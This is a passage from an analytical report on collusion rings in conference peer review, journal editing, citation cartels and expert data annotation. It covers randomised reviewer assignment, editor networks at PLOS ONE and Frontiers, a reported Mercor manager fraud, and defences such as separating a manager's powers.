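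A low *ρ* also makes it harder for partners to trust each other. Bids are private, so a colluder whose partner did not get the paper cannot tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. If a bid succeeds 67 percent of the time, a loyal partner will fail three times running in only 3.5 percent of cases, so three failures are good reason for suspicion. At 31 percent, a loyal partner will fail three times running in a third of cases. Xing and Brian calculate that colluders at this lower rate would have to forgive at least seven failures to avoid dropping loyal partners too often, but that if they forgave more than five, a partner would do better to stop bidding. This argument applies to strangers, since old friends can believe each other or sit together while they bid.

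### Caps, cycles and penalties

The most direct way to lower *ρ* is to cap it. Jecmen and colleagues replace the usual yes-or-no assignment with probabilities. Let *S*ᵣₚ be the score of reviewer *r* for paper *p*, and *F*ᵣₚ the probability that *r* gets *p*. The software chooses the probabilities that

maximise Σ *S*ᵣₚ*F*ᵣₚ, subject to 0 ≤ *F*ᵣₚ ≤ *Q*ᵣₚ

where *Q*ᵣₚ is a cap that the organisers set. Each reviewer's probabilities may add up to no more than their maximum load, and each paper's must add up to exactly the number of reviews it needs. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly even for large conferences. A second step draws an actual assignment that respects all the limits and gives every pair its chosen probability.

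Suppose two reviewers each review one of two papers, and each has a match score of 0.9 for the paper in their own field and 0.5 for the other. Without a cap, both get the paper in their own field, for a total of 1.8. If the chance of any pairing is capped at 50 percent, the software picks that assignment half the time and the reverse, which totals 1.0, the other half. The average total is then 1.4, a loss of 22 percent. Large conferences lose less because most papers have several good reviewers. On the ICLR data, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a 50 percent cap kept 90.8 percent of the best possible total.

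The guarantee holds however cleverly a reviewer bids, and organisers do not have to know who is dishonest. They can also require that no two reviewers of the same paper come from the same group, such as a university. When Jecmen and colleagues divided the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15, this rule caused no loss beyond that from the cap. But with a cap of 50 percent, a colluder can still be assigned the paper they want up to half the time, and the method does nothing about what reviewers write once they have the paper.

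In 2021 other computer scientists proposed assigning papers to reviewers without creating review cycles. In the shortest cycle, two people review each other's papers. In a longer one, A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's. Ordinary assignments contain many short cycles. Finding the best assignment without them is computationally hard in general, but a fast approximate method works well in practice.

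Xing and Brian compared the two defences in a simulated conference of 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Banning two-person cycles barely lowered match quality, but it only reduced the success rate of simple paired bids from 31 to 26 percent and had little effect on rings of three or more. It also allows one-way favours, which a partner can repay at the next conference. Randomised assignment reduced the success rate of the most effective strategy from 67 to 31 percent and kept 96.8 percent of match quality for honest reviewers. The comparison had to be simulated because no conference releases its bidding data, and the simulated colluders are probably more skilful than most real ones. The finding that the cycle ban is weak is more reliable than the exact percentages because it follows from the rule itself.

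AAAI 2021 penalised reciprocal assignments rather than banning them. If two reviewers had bid for each other's papers, assigning both of those papers as requested reduced the total score by 0.05, so the software would still do it if the alternatives were clearly worse. Leyton-Brown and colleagues later recommended penalising each half of such a swap separately, which would also discourage one-way favours. The total score also rose by 0.1 for each different region, out of five worldwide, among a paper's reviewers. This makes it harder for a ring based in one place to get two members onto the same paper. It does not stop a reviewer from being assigned a fellow member's paper, and a chat group with members on several continents can get around it.

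The organisers also discarded suspicious-looking bids, knowing that honest people in a small subfield often bid for each other's papers. They accepted these false alarms because most papers had plenty of other qualified reviewers. An annotation vendor with eight specialists has few other qualified people to assign.

### What conferences have done since

ASPLOS, a computer architecture conference, abolished bidding in 2021. Its chairs assigned all the reviewers themselves and gave each paper at least five. They conceded that one friendly reviewer could still get a marginal paper accepted, but thought that two or three would struggle to do this for a weak paper without anyone noticing.

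NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, first randomised its assignment of reviewers to papers in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that the randomised assignment kept 98 percent of the best possible match quality. The organisers had chosen a mild setting, which capped the chance of any reviewer getting a particular paper at 90 percent. A colluder who would otherwise have been certain to get a paper might still get it nine times out of ten, so the cap seems a weak deterrent.

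In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs relied less on bids because of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) calls this an important trade-off, although it probably made reviews noisier and gave the chairs more work. With 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers, they could not check every match by hand. The change made assignments depend more on text matching, which Hsieh and colleagues had found could also be manipulated.

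ICML, another large AI conference, still let reviewers bid on papers in 2026 and relied on the threat of punishment. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that collusion over one paper may lead to the rejection of every submission by any of its authors, whether or not they knew about it. This gives senior researchers a strong reason to watch their co-authors, but it also means sometimes punishing people who did nothing wrong.

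It is hard to say which conference chose best. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody knows who is manipulating the assignment at a real conference, so nobody can measure how much manipulation a new method prevents there.

### How annotators could steer their assignments

Vendors seldom publish how they choose checkers, so the comparison with conferences relies on inference. The riskiest arrangement is probably a queue where checkers pick their own tasks, because a checker who opens a friend's task is certain to get it, while a conference reviewer who bids on a friend's paper only improves the chances of being assigned it.

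Assigning tasks at random makes it harder for checkers to get a friend's work, but only if they can't skip tasks freely. Suppose 20 tasks are waiting and a friend wrote one of them. A checker who can't skip has a 5 percent chance of getting it. With three skips the chance is 20 percent, and with unlimited skips it is 100 percent. Peer reviewers can use refusals in the same way, and AAAI 2021 ignored a reviewer's refusals if they outnumbered the positive bids by more than six to one. A vendor can't abolish skips, because an honest chemist must be able to turn down a task they don't understand, but it can allow only a few and ask for a reason.

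If a vendor matches checkers to tasks by the skills they list, a ring can also adjust its members' profiles. Demanding more evidence helped against manipulated text matching, and a vendor could likewise rely on annotators' completed tasks instead of their self-descriptions. New annotators have no completed tasks, so they would need a broader test of their knowledge before checking anyone's work.

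When a project has a chat group for questions about the guidelines, annotators learn who else is working on it. They can find partners there and warn each other about anyone who fails to return a favour. Closing the group would hurt honest annotators, who need answers, and a ring would carry on in a private chat. It seems better to keep the group and hide checkers' names and task identifiers.

In Xing and Brian's model, the conditions look mostly more favourable to collusion in annotation than in peer review. Approving a task can take one click, so the effort *e* is close to zero, while a peer reviewer has to write something that other reviewers will believe. Annotators can exchange favours every day instead of every few months. In a self-service queue, *ρ* is close to 1. But approval of one task is worth far less than acceptance of a conference paper, and partners on a short project may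 not meet again.

A friendly checker also has more power than a friendly reviewer. In the simulated conference, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance only from 25.0 to 28.2 percent, partly because the partner wrote one of three reviews and often wasn't assigned the paper. If an annotation task has a single checker, that person's approval is enough to get the work accepted.

Annotators often check one another, as the 31 life scientists behind the *VIALS* benchmark did. A vendor could instead divide them at random into writers and checkers for the length of a project. This rules out review cycles, because writers never check anything. A friend is still just as likely to check a writer's work, since the writer's friends are as likely as anyone else to become checkers. The split only prevents the writer from repaying the favour in kind during that project. That would hinder strangers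 more than friends, who can wait for a later project or share the money.

### What a random draw can do in a small pool

Suppose the vendor has closed all these routes and draws two checkers at random from everyone except the annotator who did the work. If the pool has *n* people and that annotator belongs to a ring of four, the chance that both checkers are also in the ring is 3/(*n* − 1) × 2/(*n* − 2), because three other members can be drawn first and, if one is, two are left for the second draw. The chance that at least one checker is in the ring is 1 − (*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)).

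| People in the pool | Both checkers in the ring | At least one in the ring | A particular colleague is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 29% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 30% | 11% |
| 200 | 0.015% | 3% | 1% |

In a pool of 200, the random draw practically solves the problem. If the member submits 50 tasks, the chance that even one goes to two fellow members is below 1 percent. In a pool of 20 that chance is 59 percent, although two honest checkers still review most of the member's work. In a pool of eight, about seven of the 50 tasks will go to two fellow members without the ring manipulating anything.

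No algorithm can lower the cap below 2/7, or 29 percent, because two of the seven possible checkers must take each task, so their probabilities must add up to two. Jecmen and colleagues had the same problem with a data set of 24 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviews, but with a cap of 10 percent the probabilities could add up to only 2.4.

How much the ring gains depends on what the vendor does when checkers disagree. If both must approve, the ring has to fill both places, which a ring of two can never do. In the pool of eight, adding a third checker and letting the majority decide raises the ring's chance of controlling the result from 14 to 37 percent, even though it sounds stricter. If all three must approve, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

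However, requiring unanimity lets any one member of the ring block an honest annotator's work. With two checkers per item in the pool of eight, that work reaches at least one ring member 86 percent of the time. Conferences call this torpedo reviewing. When checkers disagree, a vendor should therefore ask someone else instead of automatically rejecting the work.

In a small field, one of the two checkers should always come from outside the pool and have no ties to the ring, so that the ring cannot fill both places, however large its share of the pool. The vendor may have to pay an academic who does no other annotation, since a second vendor may employ the same specialists. This is expensive, but the vendor could reserve it for the most important tasks, or for a random sample that annotators cannot predict.

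Removing known associates from the draw costs less. If the vendor knows about one of the member's three friends in the pool of eight and excludes that friend, the chance of drawing two friendly checkers falls from 14 to 7 percent. The chance of drawing at least one is still 60 percent, because the exclusion also leaves fewer people to draw from. A random draw also gives no protection if somebody can override it, and a project manager who reassigns late or disputed tasks by hand usually can.

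## Editors and managers who approve their associates' work

A ring of colluding annotators gains more from a project manager who can override the random assignment of reviewers than from several extra members. In a large pool, random assignment will almost never send a member's work to two fellow members, but a manager who belongs to the ring can send them all of it.

A journal's handling editor can approve an associate's paper because the editor both picks the reviewers and makes the decision. An author with a friendly editor may need no other help, while an author with one friendly reviewer still has to convince the other reviewers and the editor. The editor can also do this for many authors. If each paper has two reviewers, an editor who approves 50 papers this way has the same effect as 100 friendly reviews, two for each paper.

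### The PLOS ONE editors

PLOS ONE is a very large open-access journal that relies on thousands of volunteer editors. In March 2022 one of its editors noticed that a single author had submitted at least 40 agriculture manuscripts in ten months. Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022) reports that the journal's ethics team found the same names recurring among the authors and editors, and that within a month the list of suspicious submissions had grown from 50 to more than 300. The journal had already published about 100 of them.

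Authors often requested a particular editor. The editor took the paper without disclosing a recent collaboration with an author or recent work at the same institution, then invited reviewers who also had undisclosed ties to the authors. Authors requested one editor on a quarter of the submissions, and that editor managed more than 30 submissions.

The submissions listed more than 1,700 authors, but about three-quarters appeared only once and were probably not responsible. A core of 41 authors and editors had each been involved in ten or more submissions. About three-quarters of the editors involved had joined the board since 2020, when the submissions began, and had published with one another. Some may have joined to handle their friends' papers, though a journal that needs more agriculture editors will also tend to recruit people who know each other.

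The ethics team's case did not depend on duplicated images or plagiarised text. Renee Hoch, who managed the team, said one or two of the articles might not have seemed so serious on their own. The three corresponding authors who answered Retraction Watch all disputed the retractions. One said he had requested two other editors and that the journal's staff had chosen the editor who handled his paper.

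In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (PNAS, 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues tested whether such editors stand out statistically. They collected the 276,956 articles that PLOS ONE published between 2006 and November 2023, and the names of the 18,329 editors who accepted them. They looked at which articles the journal had retracted (702) and which had received comments on PubPeer (2,241), a website where readers mostly report problems with published papers.

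A busy editor will probably accept a few papers that the journal later retracts, and retractions are more common for some years than others. The test allows for both. It treats each article as having the retraction rate of its year and asks how likely the editor's record would be by chance. If an editor accepted *n* articles, of which the journal retracted *k*, the probability is

*p* = P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ ≥ *k*)

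where each *X* is 1 if the journal retracts that article and 0 otherwise. The sum follows what statisticians call a Poisson binomial distribution, which is like the number of heads from coins that are all weighted differently.

Suppose an editor accepted 40 articles in a year when the journal retracted 0.2 percent and 10 in a year when it retracted 1 percent. The expected number of retractions is 0.18. Three or more would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, but among 18,329 editors, some could have results that unlikely by chance alone. If the researchers had flagged every editor with a *p* below 0.05, they could have accused about 900 innocent people.

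They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks all *m* editors from the smallest *p* to the largest, finds the last rank *i* at which *p* is no more than 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and flags everyone up to that rank. On average, at most about one in twenty of the flagged editors will be flagged by chance. The procedure flagged 22 editors for retractions, which implies a cut-off of about 6 in 100,000. The editor in the example would not be flagged for three retractions but would be for four, which have a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

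The same test on PubPeer comments flagged 33 editors. Richardson and colleagues also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often, although they could reliably identify only 8.8 percent of authors. In total they flagged 45 editors, including those whose own submissions went to other flagged editors suspiciously often. These 45 made up 0.25 percent of all editors and handled 1.3 percent of the articles, but 30.2 percent of the retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that the journal retracted.

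These percentages imply that the journal retracted about 6 percent of the articles the 45 editors accepted, compared with roughly 0.2 percent of those accepted by other editors. Most of the articles the 45 accepted have not been retracted, either because they are sound or because nobody has examined them closely.

When the researchers mapped who had handled whose papers, they found a dense cluster of editors who served between 2020 and 2023. *Nature* later counted 19 people in four countries, according to *Bad apples identified*, a blog post that quotes its report. These editors sent most of their submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted. The retraction notices are nearly identical, and each describes the article as part of a series with suspect authorship, competing interests and peer review.

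The wording of those notices matches the journal's own investigation in 2022, so to some extent the test flagged editors whom PLOS ONE had already caught. The journal retracted their papers as a group because it distrusted how the papers had been handled, which raised the editors' retraction counts. The series of about 100 papers could account for nearly half of the roughly 212 retractions attributed to the 45 editors. The 30.2 percent figure is therefore good evidence of how much damage a few editors can do, but weaker evidence that the test would have found them without the journal's investigation. PubPeer comments are a more independent measure, because readers often post them before a journal acts.

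The test also can't distinguish a corrupt editor from a careless one. *Nature*'s reporters identified five editors who had handled 15 percent of PLOS ONE's retracted articles, as Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system* recounts. The botanist Shahid Farooq had edited 79 articles, and the journal retracted 52 of them. Farooq told *Nature* that he had based his decisions on the reviewers' reports and lacked the tools to detect conflicts of interest. Reese Richardson, the study's lead author, thought some editors might be taking bribes and others might have informal arrangements with colleagues. A journal needs to know whether an editor was corrupt or careless before it punishes anyone, but it has good reason to take away the editor's power in either case.

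Speed was a weaker clue than in the early cases of fake reviewers. The test flagged 88 PLOS ONE editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but it flagged only seven authors whose papers went to those editors unusually often. The journal had once encouraged editors to work quickly.

### How published names exposed a network at Frontiers

Frontiers, another open-access publisher, prints the reviewers' names on every article it accepts. A reader noticed that an article's reviewer had an undisclosed conflict of interest and told the publisher. Its staff then examined the authors' earlier submissions, publications and co-authors. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025), the publisher's own statement, describes a network of about 35 authors who had reviewed or edited each other's work without disclosing their ties and had manipulated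 citations.

Frontiers retracted 122 articles from five journals, including 53 from *Frontiers in Psychology* and 33 from *Frontiers in Environmental Science*, according to the list it gave Retraction Watch for *Frontiers to retract 122 articles*. The publisher also linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers, but it said only that these deserve further scrutiny, so they are not confirmed cases of fraud. Even for the 122, according to the retraction notices, the investigation could not determine whether every author, editor and reviewer knew about the misconduct.

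Most of the retracted papers appeared in 2022, when Frontiers asked reviewers and editors to declare conflicts of interest but had no check on whether their declarations were true. It has since added such a check to its screening software. Publishing reviewers' and editors' names did not deter the network, whose members reviewed under their own names, but it let an outsider who knew the field discover what the publisher had missed.

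How much data a publisher releases also affects whether it appears to have a problem. Researchers can look for editor networks at PLOS ONE and Hindawi because both release handling editors' names in bulk. When Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan asked the 30 largest publishers for such data, the few that replied refused, as they report in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023). A publisher with no known editor networks may have none, or may just be harder to inspect.

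### Guest editors

Guest editors can approve their associates' work even more easily than ordinary editors can, because they may choose the authors as well as the reviewers. Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, relied heavily on guest-edited special issues. In April 2022 a chief editor at one of its journals questioned some of the papers in one special issue. The publisher's investigators extended their inquiry to the rest of the journal and beyond. They found a few people who had written very many reviews, and reviewers who returned reports extremely quickly. Hindawi told Retraction Watch that it suspected rings of reviewers and editors cooperating to get manuscripts published, some of them apparently from paper mills (*Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers*, 2022).

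Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi's special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023. The pause cost $9 million in revenue in one quarter, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023). Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 articles that year by December, and that Wiley put the lost revenue for its financial year at $35–40 million. Not all of these papers went through a corrupt guest editor, but the losses show how expensive it is to give people editorial power without checking until later how they used it.

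Liu and colleagues compared special issues with ordinary ones at three large open-access publishers, counting papers whose editor had recently collaborated with an author or shared an affiliation with one. At Hindawi, these made up 6.68 percent of papers in special issues and 1 percent in ordinary ones. The shares were 9.95 and 4.35 percent at Frontiers, and 2.77 and 2.01 percent at MDPI. Some of the gap is innocent, since a special issue on a narrow topic draws on a small community, but at Hindawi the share was more than six times as high in special issues.

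The problem continued after the Hindawi affair. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that Elsevier had retracted 120 papers from guest-edited issues of the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* since June 2026. The notices cite systematic and coordinated manipulation of peer review. Elsevier learned of possible manipulation in 2025 and says it has since tightened its checks on guest editors. Most of the retracted papers date from 2024 and 2025, and the journal had grown from nearly 5,000 articles in 2023 to over 9,600 in 2024. Elsevier did not answer a question about the growth, but a journal that nearly doubles its output in a year has to find many new people to trust with decisions.

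Fabian Wittmers, a biologist at Oregon State University, had meanwhile reported 352 of the journal's papers as suspicious. Elsevier retracted one of them for manipulated review and 11 for other reasons, and may still be investigating some of the rest. Still, the small overlap suggests that reading papers catches different frauds than tracing who handled them. Similarly, an expert who audits finished annotation tasks could miss a ring of annotators whose work looks competent.

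Editors can be rewarded for a favour with authorship instead of money, which leaves a trace in the paper's author list but not on a bank statement. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) examined a Russian business that sold authorship of papers. Some of its offers openly reserved one place in the author list for an editor of the journal. Of 21 suspect papers found in MDPI journals, 20 had co-authors linked to the same Eastern European country, and some of those co-authors edited MDPI journals or their special issues.

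MDPI limits guest editors' own papers to 25 percent of a special issue. Times Higher Education's *Guest editors use special issues to ‘publish in support of self’* describes a study that found 1,781 special issues in which guest editors' own papers made up more than half of the total. MDPI replied that a single paper by a guest editor can put a small issue over the usual limit. The cap is easy to enforce but does little to stop a collusion ring, because a guest editor can fill the other 75 percent with papers by friends.

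### What rules on editors' ties achieve

EditorCheck, a tool from the University of Toulouse, automatically checks whether the editor who handled a published article had previously written papers with any of its authors. PLOS forbids editors to handle work by anyone they have published with in the past five years, while MDPI's limit is three years. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) reports that the developers ran the tool on 340,000 PLOS articles and 172,000 MDPI articles and presented the results at a conference on 15 October 2026. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Mundo pequeno* reports more than 8,000 breaches at PLOS and about 2,500 at MDPI. ScienceWatchdog.id's *Ribuan Artikel Ilmiah Memiliki Potensi Konflik Kepentingan antara Editor dan Penulis* (2026) gives the exact total as 10,695, or about 2 percent of the articles.

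PLOS helped test the tool. The developers stress that a breach does not prove dishonest review. Jesús Mena-Chalco, a Brazilian computer scientist quoted by Pesquisa FAPESP, points out that the tool can't detect a friendship between people who haven't published together, and that it may flag two people who have never spoken because they were among hundreds of authors on one paper. He also doubts that every field could function if editors had to avoid everyone they know.

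Liu and colleagues had earlier studied half a million papers from six publishers. Papers by an editor's recent collaborators tended to be accepted faster than others in the same journal and year. This held only when the earlier collaboration had fewer than 20 authors, and the gap was wider for smaller teams. Favouritism would produce this pattern, since people in small teams know each other better. But an editor may also work faster on a familiar topic, and the study could not rule this out. Such ties were not a sign of a bad journal. PNAS had the highest share of the six publishers, at 10.5 percent of papers.

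The rules against these ties have had mixed results. In July 2011 PNAS banned editors from handling papers by anyone they had collaborated with in the previous 24 months. The share of such papers immediately fell from 10.3 to 8.5 percent. Four years later it was about 6.9 percent, compared with the 13.3 percent it would have reached on the earlier trend. The ban therefore roughly halved these cases, but thousands of authors could see that editors were still breaking it. The researchers found no effect when PNAS extended the period to 48 months in 2014, or when PLOS recommended in 2015 that editors step aside. PNAS and PLOS had retracted only three papers for such ties.

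One reason for ignoring the rules is that the best-qualified editor often knows the authors. Liu and colleagues estimated each editor's expertise from their publications and looked for a replacement on the same board without ties to the authors. In about 70 percent of cases, they found one who fitted the paper even better. In the other 30 percent, the journal would have had to accept a less suitable editor. Ignoring collaborations with more than ten authors lowered that figure to 21 percent. A journal could therefore enforce its rule most of the time without losing expertise. But a vendor with six chemists has far fewer possible replacements than PLOS ONE, which has thousands of editors.

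### A manager at Mercor

A vendor's account or project manager can have even more power than a guest editor, since the manager may also decide who gets paid. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the lead manager for Mercor's work with Anthropic recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Two sources said the payments came to light because contractors on several projects had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic. In early 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told staff that an employee had embezzled money and no longer worked there.

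Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Forbes that the company had recovered the bonuses and that customers had lost no money. The manager and Anthropic declined to comment.

In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former employee added that the project needed people with doctoral-level knowledge of computer science, and that the manager had his father do most of the work. According to the former employee, Mercor's payroll system could not make daily payments, so the manager often paid contractors through the app Venmo and recorded the money as special bonuses. Hagberg said that the founders had not known about this practice, but the former employee called it an open secret among early staff. A new hire reported the bonuses in late December 2025.

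If this account is right, some of the money may have paid for real work, and the father may have done it well, but the developer could not have known. It had ordered data from a network of vetted experts and, by this account, received mostly the work of one man, on a project his son was running.

The manager was caught because the bonuses did not match the bills, and nobody has said that a checker noticed anything wrong with the data. This is partly encouraging, because vendors have payment records to audit and journals usually do not. But a manager who sent work to friends at the normal rate and approved it would leave no such discrepancy.

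Forbes also reports, from multiple sources, that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to pass identity checks and work for the company. This suspicion is about the workers' identities and does not show that anyone coordinated their labels.

The same is true of the trade in Outlier accounts. The public evidence from both companies concerns money and identity, and neither case documents a ring that biased labels. The lack of a case like PLOS ONE's does not show that there are no such rings, because the people who exposed the publishing networks could look up who had approved what, and outsiders cannot do this with training data. A vendor that found a ring would also have a commercial reason to deal with it quietly.

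### Dividing a manager's powers

Banks and accountants have long used separation of duties, meaning that no one person can carry out every step of a transaction. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026), a design for a journal in which authors review papers instead of paying fees, builds this into its software. Editors can submit papers to their own journal, but the software then hides the reviewers' names and confidential comments from them and blocks them from every editorial action on those papers. Editors also cannot change their own balance of review credits.

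Software rules of this kind are inexpensive and don't rely on anyone remembering them. However, the block on editorial actions applies only when the editor is an author, so it would not have stopped the PLOS ONE cluster, whose members handled each other's papers. A vendor would have to divide the powers so that one person recruits annotators, another assigns the work and a third authorises pay, because a manager who wanted to favour a relative would then need accomplices.

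Complete separation would be slow when a client wants 50 experts by the next morning. A more practical rule would let a manager run a project alone but require a second signature to override the random draw, pay a bonus or accept work that a checker had rejected. The software would choose the second signer at random from outside the project. If a dishonest manager had one accomplice among 20 other managers, only 5 percent of the requests would reach the accomplice.

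The other 95 percent would reach honest people, who might sign without looking. A Frontiers survey presented at the Peer Review Congress gives some reason to worry about this. In 67 percent of 478 responses, handling editors who had left an AI-assisted check unamended on some or all manuscripts said they expected the editorial office to deal with it. A second signature may even make the first person less careful. The vendor should therefore state what each person must verify and occasionally test them with a request they should refuse.

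The record at PLOS and MDPI suggests that the vendor's software should also check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a task. A rule that relies on people to recuse themselves will mostly exclude those who are honest about their conflicts. For academics, joint papers are a useful signal if large collaborations are excluded. For lawyers and physicians, a vendor would have to rely on referrals, shared employers and payment details. None of these would reliably reveal an old friend, but payment details might have revealed a manager's father.

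In a small pool, a strict rule against approving associates' work may leave nobody to do the checking. The tie should then be disclosed to the developer, and someone outside the pool should give a second opinion. The main reason for disclosure is that a developer who knows about the tie can have the work checked again. In a survey of the public by Liu and colleagues, people trusted a finding less when they learned of an undisclosed tie between editor and author, but not when the journal had disclosed the tie and explained how it had ensured impartiality. This is only weak support for disclosure in annotation, because reassuring readers doesn't protect them from a bad paper.

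### Putting names to approvals

Publishing names exposed the Frontiers network and made both the PLOS ONE analysis and EditorCheck possible. A serious drawback is that named reviewers can be intimidated. Members of the conference ring that Littman described threatened honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. A young chemist who wants to reject a senior colleague's work may approve it instead, for fear of losing a reference or a job. Publishing names would also help a ring enforce its bargains, since members could see who had returned a favour.

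Frontiers names reviewers only on accepted papers, which protects reviewers whose objections succeed but can be unfair to those who are overruled. Robin Kok, a health scientist, complained about this in a post that a commenter copied under Retraction Watch's report. Kok had wanted to reject a badly flawed analysis, but if the other two reviewers prevailed, the journal would print Kok's name on it. Withdrawing from the review would have avoided this but removed the paper's only critic.

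A vendor can get much of the benefit without revealing names to colleagues. It can record who assigned, checked, overrode and paid for every task, hide those names from annotators, and show them to an auditor who does not report to the project's manager. Nobody on the project should be able to edit the record. The developer could receive the same record with a permanent code in place of each name, and could still see if one checker had approved nearly all of another person's work.

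The reader who exposed the Frontiers network had to recognise that two named people had worked together, and could not have done so from codes. An auditor with no background in spectroscopy will not know which spectroscopists shared a laboratory. For its most important projects, a developer could pay a specialist from outside the pool to review the real names under a confidentiality agreement. That specialist may know some of the people involved, which would help them spot connections but could also bias them, and this is a reason to ask more than one.

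## Citation cartels: raising one another's scores

A ring can gain more by raising a score that others use to judge all its members' work than by approving one associate's paper. In science, such scores are mostly counts of citations, the references one paper makes to another. A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise these scores. Some rings do this as well as fraudulent reviewing, as the network at Frontiers did. Journal cartels usually try to raise the journal impact factor, which many universities treat as a sign of a journal's quality.

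### How a partner journal moves an impact factor

Clarivate, the company behind the citation database Web of Science, publishes impact factors every June in its Journal Citation Reports. According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), a journal's impact factor for 2025 is

(citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

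Suppose a journal published 100 articles and reviews in 2023 and 2024, and other papers cited them 150 times in 2025. Its 2025 impact factor is 1.5. If the editor of a partner journal arranges another 200 citations that year, the impact factor rises to 350/100, or 3.5, although the articles are no better.

The same 200 citations would do little for a large journal. One with 2,000 articles and 3,000 citations would go from 1.5 citations per article to 1.6. It therefore takes fewer citations to inflate a small journal's score.

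Members of a citation cartel don't have to write anything false. Each article they cite may be sound and even relevant, so a reader who checks the references one at a time may find nothing wrong. But only citations to articles from the previous two years count, so a cartel has to concentrate its citations on recent articles, a pattern investigators can look for.

### Self-citation, stacking and coercion

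The simplest method is self-citation, in which a journal's papers cite other papers in that journal. Some of this is normal, since authors often build on a journal's earlier articles. In one extreme case, self-citations supplied 92 percent of the citations behind the 2024 impact factor of *Media Education*, according to Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025). Self-citation is easy to spot because it involves only one journal.

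In citation stacking, a donor journal cites a recipient journal at an unusually high rate. These citations don't raise the donor's own impact factor, but the two journals may share an editor or publisher, or the recipient may cite the donor in return.

The best-known case of stacking came to light after a scientist tipped off Phil Davis, a publishing consultant. Davis (2012) reported in *The Emergence of a Citation Cartel* that the impact factor of *Cell Transplantation* rose from 3.482 in 2006 to 6.204 in 2010. Two journals that had never cited it before 2010 began citing it heavily that year. One of them, *Medical Science Monitor*, published a review with 490 references, of which 445 were to recent articles in *Cell Transplantation*, 44 were to recent articles in *Medical Science Monitor* itself, and one was to something else. Three of the review's authors were editors of *Cell Transplantation*.

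Thomson Reuters, which published the rankings at the time, excluded the other donor, *The Scientific World Journal*, from the 2011 edition. Retraction Watch (2012) reports that two retractions followed, apparently because of the exclusion.

In 2013 Thomson Reuters suspended four Brazilian medical journals whose editors had agreed to publish articles citing one another's journals. Each journal cited the others rather than itself, so a check for self-citation would have missed the arrangement. One of the editors said they were responding to a government system that graded graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals they published in.

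Coerced citation is when an editor or reviewer makes an author add references as a condition of acceptance. Fisch (2026), in *Uncovering a “citation ring”*, describes an allegation of this kind against Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China, who has published more than 440 articles in ten years with over 1,000 co-authors. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville who examined the editors' names that publishers print with articles, alleges that Gadekallu and his co-authors passed review assignments to one another and then insisted that authors cite their work. Gadekallu denies any coordination, pressure or exchange over citations. If the allegation is right, the group could demand citations because it controlled reviewing, and a rule against editors handling their associates' papers would not have been enough to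 stop it, because the authors being pressured could be strangers to the group.

Individual researchers can also benefit from citation cartels without moving any journal's impact factor. In 2023 Clarivate left mathematics out of its annual list of highly cited researchers because it considered the field too vulnerable to manipulation. Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, and many specialities have few active members, so a few arranged citations can put someone among the most cited in the world. Four of the 20 journals that Clarivate penalised in 2025 were in mathematics, and self-citations made up 49 to 75 percent of the citations behind their impact factors.

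### What Clarivate suppresses

When Clarivate finds that citations have distorted a journal's impact factor, it suppresses the figure, usually for one year. To measure self-citation, it ranks the journals in a subject category with and without their self-citations and checks how far each one moves. To find stacking, it examines how much of the recipient's score came from the donor and how many of the donor's citations fell in the two years that count toward the impact factor. It also looks for individual papers that cite the recipient almost exclusively. New journals are exempt from the stacking test because all their articles are recent.

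Clarivate suppressed the impact factors of 20 journals in 2025. Sixteen had excessive self-citation, and the other four formed two stacking pairs, each with a donor journal that heavily cited a recipient. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31 percent of the citations counted in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17 percent for *Chemical Methodologies*. In both pairs, more than four-fifths of the donor's citations to the recipient were to papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor.

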